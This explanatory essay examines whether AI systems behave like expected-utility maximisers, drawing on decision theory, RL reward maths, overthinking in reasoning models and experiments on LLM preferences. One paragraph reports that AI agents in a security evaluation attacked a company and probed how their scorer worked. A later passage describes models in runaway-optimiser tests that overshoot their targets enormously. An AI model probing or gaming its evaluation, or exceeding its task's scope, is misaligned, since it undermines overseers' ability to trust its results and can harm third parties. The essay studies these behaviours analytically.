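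A more permissive rule, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney has explored, treats small improvements differently from long shots. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach at least one. On Tarsney's proposal, an agent is rational as long as its preferences respect dominance. The agent must choose the hospital's new procedure when the two procedures are otherwise alike, because the new one is more likely to cure the patient. Buchak's theory and the 1992 version of prospect theory require the same choice.

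None of the devil's trades, considered alone, dominates the one before, because each lowers the chance of getting any extra life at all. The agent may therefore stop whenever it likes. Kosonen explains that the agent has less freedom if it is also very uncertain about how much good there will be regardless of its choice. With enough of this uncertainty, an option with higher expected utility comes to dominate, though less readily when its advantage lies in a tiny chance of something vast. The rule still requires a fanatical choice in some cases, but without such uncertainty it may require very little. For example, if the new procedure leaves every patient with a sore arm, neither procedure dominates the other, and the agent may choose either, even when the infection is fatal.

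## Whether today's AI systems behave this way

Nobody writes a utility function like the broom's into a language model. The main theoretical reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility anyway is that money pumps can exploit agents that violate the axioms. Developers will want systems that nobody can exploit this way, so a highly developed system should satisfy the axioms and act like a maximiser. Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it.

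### The argument from exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument into three claims and rejects all of them: that violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The claim about the axioms fails for Continuity, because nobody has found a money pump for it. The nearest thing is an agent so averse to some outcome that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and the same penny to avoid any smaller risk. This is odd, but the agent isn't certain to lose, because the penny removes a risk it cares about. Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, argues that AI agents that violate Completeness can't be money-pumped either, though Bales suspects they can. The lack of a money pump for Continuity makes little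 difference to whether small improvements count, which depends on Independence.

The claim that AI will avoid exploitation matters more here. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's own preferences are transitive. Companies run this way still survive in competitive markets. Bales points out that a money pump does no harm unless somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could also use fraud, threats or better information, which work even on agents with perfectly consistent preferences.

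Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on other improvements, such as making it better at finance. Exact maximising is computationally intractable when the description of the world is detailed enough. An AI that designs its own successor may also prefer that the successor not be consistent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it built a successor that preferred A to C, the successor would pay to exchange C for A, even though its designer prefers C.

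These objections work well against the claim that advanced AI will never be exploitable. They leave room for a weaker claim that Bales thinks is more plausible: development pushes AI towards approximating a maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often or that people are likely to exploit. The strength of that pressure probably depends on how much a small improvement matters in practice. A factory controller that ignores 0.05 percentage points of reliability at each of 1,000 steps will produce visibly worse results than its competitors, but a broom could pass every test its developers run while ignoring the last 0.05% of doubt about a cauldron.

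Bales objects to the claim about prediction on the grounds that any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent could be a maximiser that values a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. We therefore need independent evidence of what an AI values to predict what it will do, and the way developers train current systems may provide some.

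### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning resembles maximising in that it keeps pushing a network towards a higher average reward. But as Turner and Tadepalli point out, the trained network may not pursue reward itself, just as breeding cows for the highest milk yield doesn't produce cows that want to make milk. Small improvements can therefore matter in training without mattering to the trained system, or the other way round.

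In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This does not show that they maximise expected utility, because an agent might investigate the scorer either to get a high score or merely from a learned habit of investigating how its work is graded.

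The effect of small improvements on training is easier to work out. In group-normalised reinforcement learning, a common method for problems with checkable answers, the model produces a group of answers to each problem. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The weight of an answer is then

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely. An answer's weight is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has 15 correct answers, which score 1, and one wrong answer, which scores 0. The mean is 15/16 and the standard deviation is √(15/16 × 1/16) = √15/16. The wrong answer has a weight of −√15, or about −3.87, and each correct answer has a weight of 1/√15, or about 0.26, so the wrong answer counts as much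 as the 15 correct ones together.

If all 16 answers are correct, each reward equals the mean, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups become more common as the model improves.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no failure | Average number of groups for each one with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 63 |
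| 99.95% | 99.2% | 125 |

The pressure to remove the last fraction of a percent of failures weakens but doesn't disappear. A training run with a million groups at a 99.9% success rate would still include about 16,000 with a failure. The other 984,000 would waste computing time, so developers have a reason to replace problems the model has mastered with harder ones. If they do, most groups will again contain both successes and failures, and the pressure to improve will grow again.

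This reward also doesn't depend on effort. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model writes 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 50,000, so under the stopping rule there is nothing to weigh against a further check. Training will tend to make checks more frequent if they sometimes catch mistakes, and the reward won't discourage them if they make no difference.

### Models that keep checking a correct answer

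Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often continue for longer than they need to. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they can write tens or hundreds of times as much on trivial problems as models that answer directly, with hardly any gain in accuracy. Some fail to recognise that they have reached a correct answer and keep deliberating. They may keep deliberating even when told to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they have been given and start again.

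A model's extra reasoning resembles the broom's extra pails, but the broom adds water only because it makes success more likely, while longer reasoning often goes with worse results. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examines 960 attempts by the model Nemotron-4B at problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and finds that accuracy drops sharply as responses get longer. Hard problems might explain this, since they can lead to both long answers and wrong ones. Wrong attempts also contain more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of similar length, although difficulty could contribute to that too.

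A better test is to cut the same piece of reasoning at different points. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into steps and has the model answer repeatedly from the first few, then from progressively more, up to the full text. The model could have stopped at the shortest version with the highest accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also tracks correctness step by step, to find out what happens when a model reasons beyond the minimum it needs.

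Suppose a model in such a test is right 95% of the time after 1,000 tokens, 95% after 3,000 and 80% after 5,000. A maximiser that gives no weight to effort might continue from 1,000 tokens to 3,000, because its accuracy wouldn't fall. It would not continue to 5,000 if it could foresee the drop. According to the survey, accuracy often rises and then falls as length increases. A model that can't foresee the fall might still be trying to maximise its chance of being right. But discarding a correct answer after being told to use it looks more like a habit that training has failed to discourage.

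The obvious remedy is to make length costly. In the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) examines, a wrong answer still earns 0 and a correct answer of *l* tokens earns

1 − γ*l*,

where γ is a small number. Suppose γ is 1/100,000 and a model has written 10,000 tokens, so that a correct answer would now earn 0.9. If the model is 99.9% likely to be right, stopping has an expected reward of 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991. Another 500 tokens of checking would reduce the reward for a correct answer to 0.895, so the check would not be worthwhile even if it removed all doubt. If the model is only 60% likely to be right, stopping is worth 0.54, and the same check is worthwhile if it raises that chance above 0.54/0.895, or about 60.3%.

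This is how a penalty for effort should work, but group normalisation can distort it. When all 16 answers are correct, their rewards differ only because their lengths differ. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels γ, just as rescaling a utility function leaves an agent's choices the same. At a 99.9% success rate, all the answers would be correct in 98.4% of groups. Those groups would push the model towards shorter answers, and would push just as hard if γ were a thousand times smaller. Only the other 1.6% would contain a failure to learn from. *Think Dense, Not Long* finds that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often makes models perform worse. It attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem.

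### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers can also ask models directly what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models which of two possible states of the world they preferred, using pairs drawn from 500 descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers.

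Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of its utilities for each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

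To test whether models act on these utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with their highest utility just over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that their preferences have some of the structure that expected-utility theory requires. It is weaker evidence that they maximise utility, because they often named another option and the questions tested only their stated preferences, not whether they would work to bring anything about.

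The fitted utilities also leave room for small improvements to go unnoticed. The researchers treat each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so the chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose two hospital procedures have mean utilities of 0.9995 and 0.999, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model would choose the better one about 50.1% of the time. A strict maximiser would choose it every time.

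Some of the models' preferences probably come from human writing. Larger models have more similar utilities to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training data overlaps. They also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums paid up to five years later. OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted later payments as people typically do, steeply at first and then more slowly. People who discount this way may prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. They can therefore plan to wait for the larger sum and later pay to switch back to the smaller, earlier one. The pattern fitted larger models better, so scale seems to have made models more like people in this respect, even as it made them more like maximisers in others.

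### Choosing between investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on a narrower task. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and replied with a single letter without reasoning first. All twelve scored perfectly on a test of whether they favour a portfolio that is better on both measures. Scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for several others, including GPT-4o.

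The models did much worse when the options included a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to one of the first two. Adding it should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the Independence axiom. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 is perfect.

Most of the models also favoured one position in the list when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. They add that unstable preferences affect the choice only when a model is close to indifferent. But a model is close to indifferent when one option is only very slightly better, so the order of the options could affect its choice more than the improvement does.

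Buchanan and Foster fit each model's choices with a utility of

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. The chance of choosing portfolio A over B is then 1/(1 + e^(−κ(V_A − V_B))), where κ measures how sharply the model distinguishes between utilities. Suppose two portfolios are equally risky and have expected returns of 11% and 10%. With the position effect removed, the estimates imply that Gemma 4 (31B) would choose the better one about 80% of the time and Llama 3.1 (8B) only about 51%.

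These figures are for models with some randomness in their output. If a user sets the randomness to zero, a model always gives the letter with the highest internal score, so any difference in score decides the choice. In that sense every language model can maximise a score, but the score is for the letter and depends on the option's position as well as the portfolio's value.

Every model in the experiment was averse to risk, though β was nearly four times as high in the most cautious model as in the least. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to a degree of risk aversion they had chosen in advance. These results fit agents with fairly stable preferences and noisy choices. They don't show that the models look for further improvements once they have a good option, because the task ended after one letter.

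### Gambles and human habits

Other experiments compare models' choices with the predictions of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the choices of nine models largely followed expected value. But when a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value, most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of cases. Some version of prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight models, while no theory fitted those of the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, well.

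A preference for sure sums is compatible with maximising expected utility if money has diminishing marginal utility, but sensitivity to wording is harder to explain this way. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) finds that how a situation is described affects how much risk a model will take, and suggests that models acquired this bias along with human language. That seems likely, but models don't copy people in every respect. The nine models showed little consistent loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that neither expected-utility theory nor prospect theory captures the risk preferences of another model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

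Allais's choices could test whether models overvalue certainty, but random answers can produce the same result. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains this problem for a related pattern, the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure prize to a gamble but switch to the riskier option when both chances of winning are cut by the same factor.

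Suppose a model has consistent utilities but makes random errors, and it picks the sure prize 88% of the time. If the experimenter divides both chances by four, the difference in expected utility also falls to a quarter of its size. Under a standard assumption about the errors (the same formula as for the portfolios), the model now picks the smaller, likelier prize only 62% of the time. It will switch from the safer option to the riskier one in about 33% of paired trials, and do the reverse in only 7%. The model would therefore seem to violate the theory systematically, although its inconsistency comes entirely from random errors. A fair test has to repeat the questions enough times to distinguish such errors from real violations.

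### Goals that a model should be able to satisfy

The tests closest to the broom's situation measure whether a model stops at a target it has been given. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest test, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step, the model chose how much to add. It got one point per unit added, but lost ten points for every unit of deviation once the quantity was more than ten units from the target. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps.

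Both models mostly succeeded. They could wait and add nothing when the level was high enough, so these results aren't evidence that they are generally unable to leave a finished task alone.

The models did much worse when they had two such quantities to control. They often performed well for a while and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units at a time, then 20, 25 and 30, and by the 99th step it was adding 325. It finished 10,978 units above the target.

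The numbers fit poorly with maximising, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that such failures resemble runaway optimisers. At the 99th step, the model gained 325 points for the units it added and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target. A model maximising the reward would have stopped adding long before, and one maximising the quantity itself would have had no reason to go up by fives, since the rules set no limit on how much it could add at once. The regular increases look more like a model continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers, which is one of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer.

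In another test, the model could divide up to ten units per step between two stocks. The reward for each stock had diminishing returns, and the model was penalised for letting the stocks become unequal. In one run, after the first ten steps, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock until it held 1,076 units, against 154 in the second. On the final step, putting ten units into the second stock instead of the first would have earned about 6.3 points rather than 0.9, and would also have reduced the penalty by ten.

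A hint about the need for balance improved the results, though some runs still failed. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier post about the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that models usually don't recover once they have gone wrong. It also suggests that reverting to unlimited maximisation may be a default that models learn in training. The experiments can't rule this out, and the researchers give no overall failure rates. An agent that repeats itself can do as much damage as one that maximises, and a penalty in its reward may not stop it, because the agent isn't responding to the reward.
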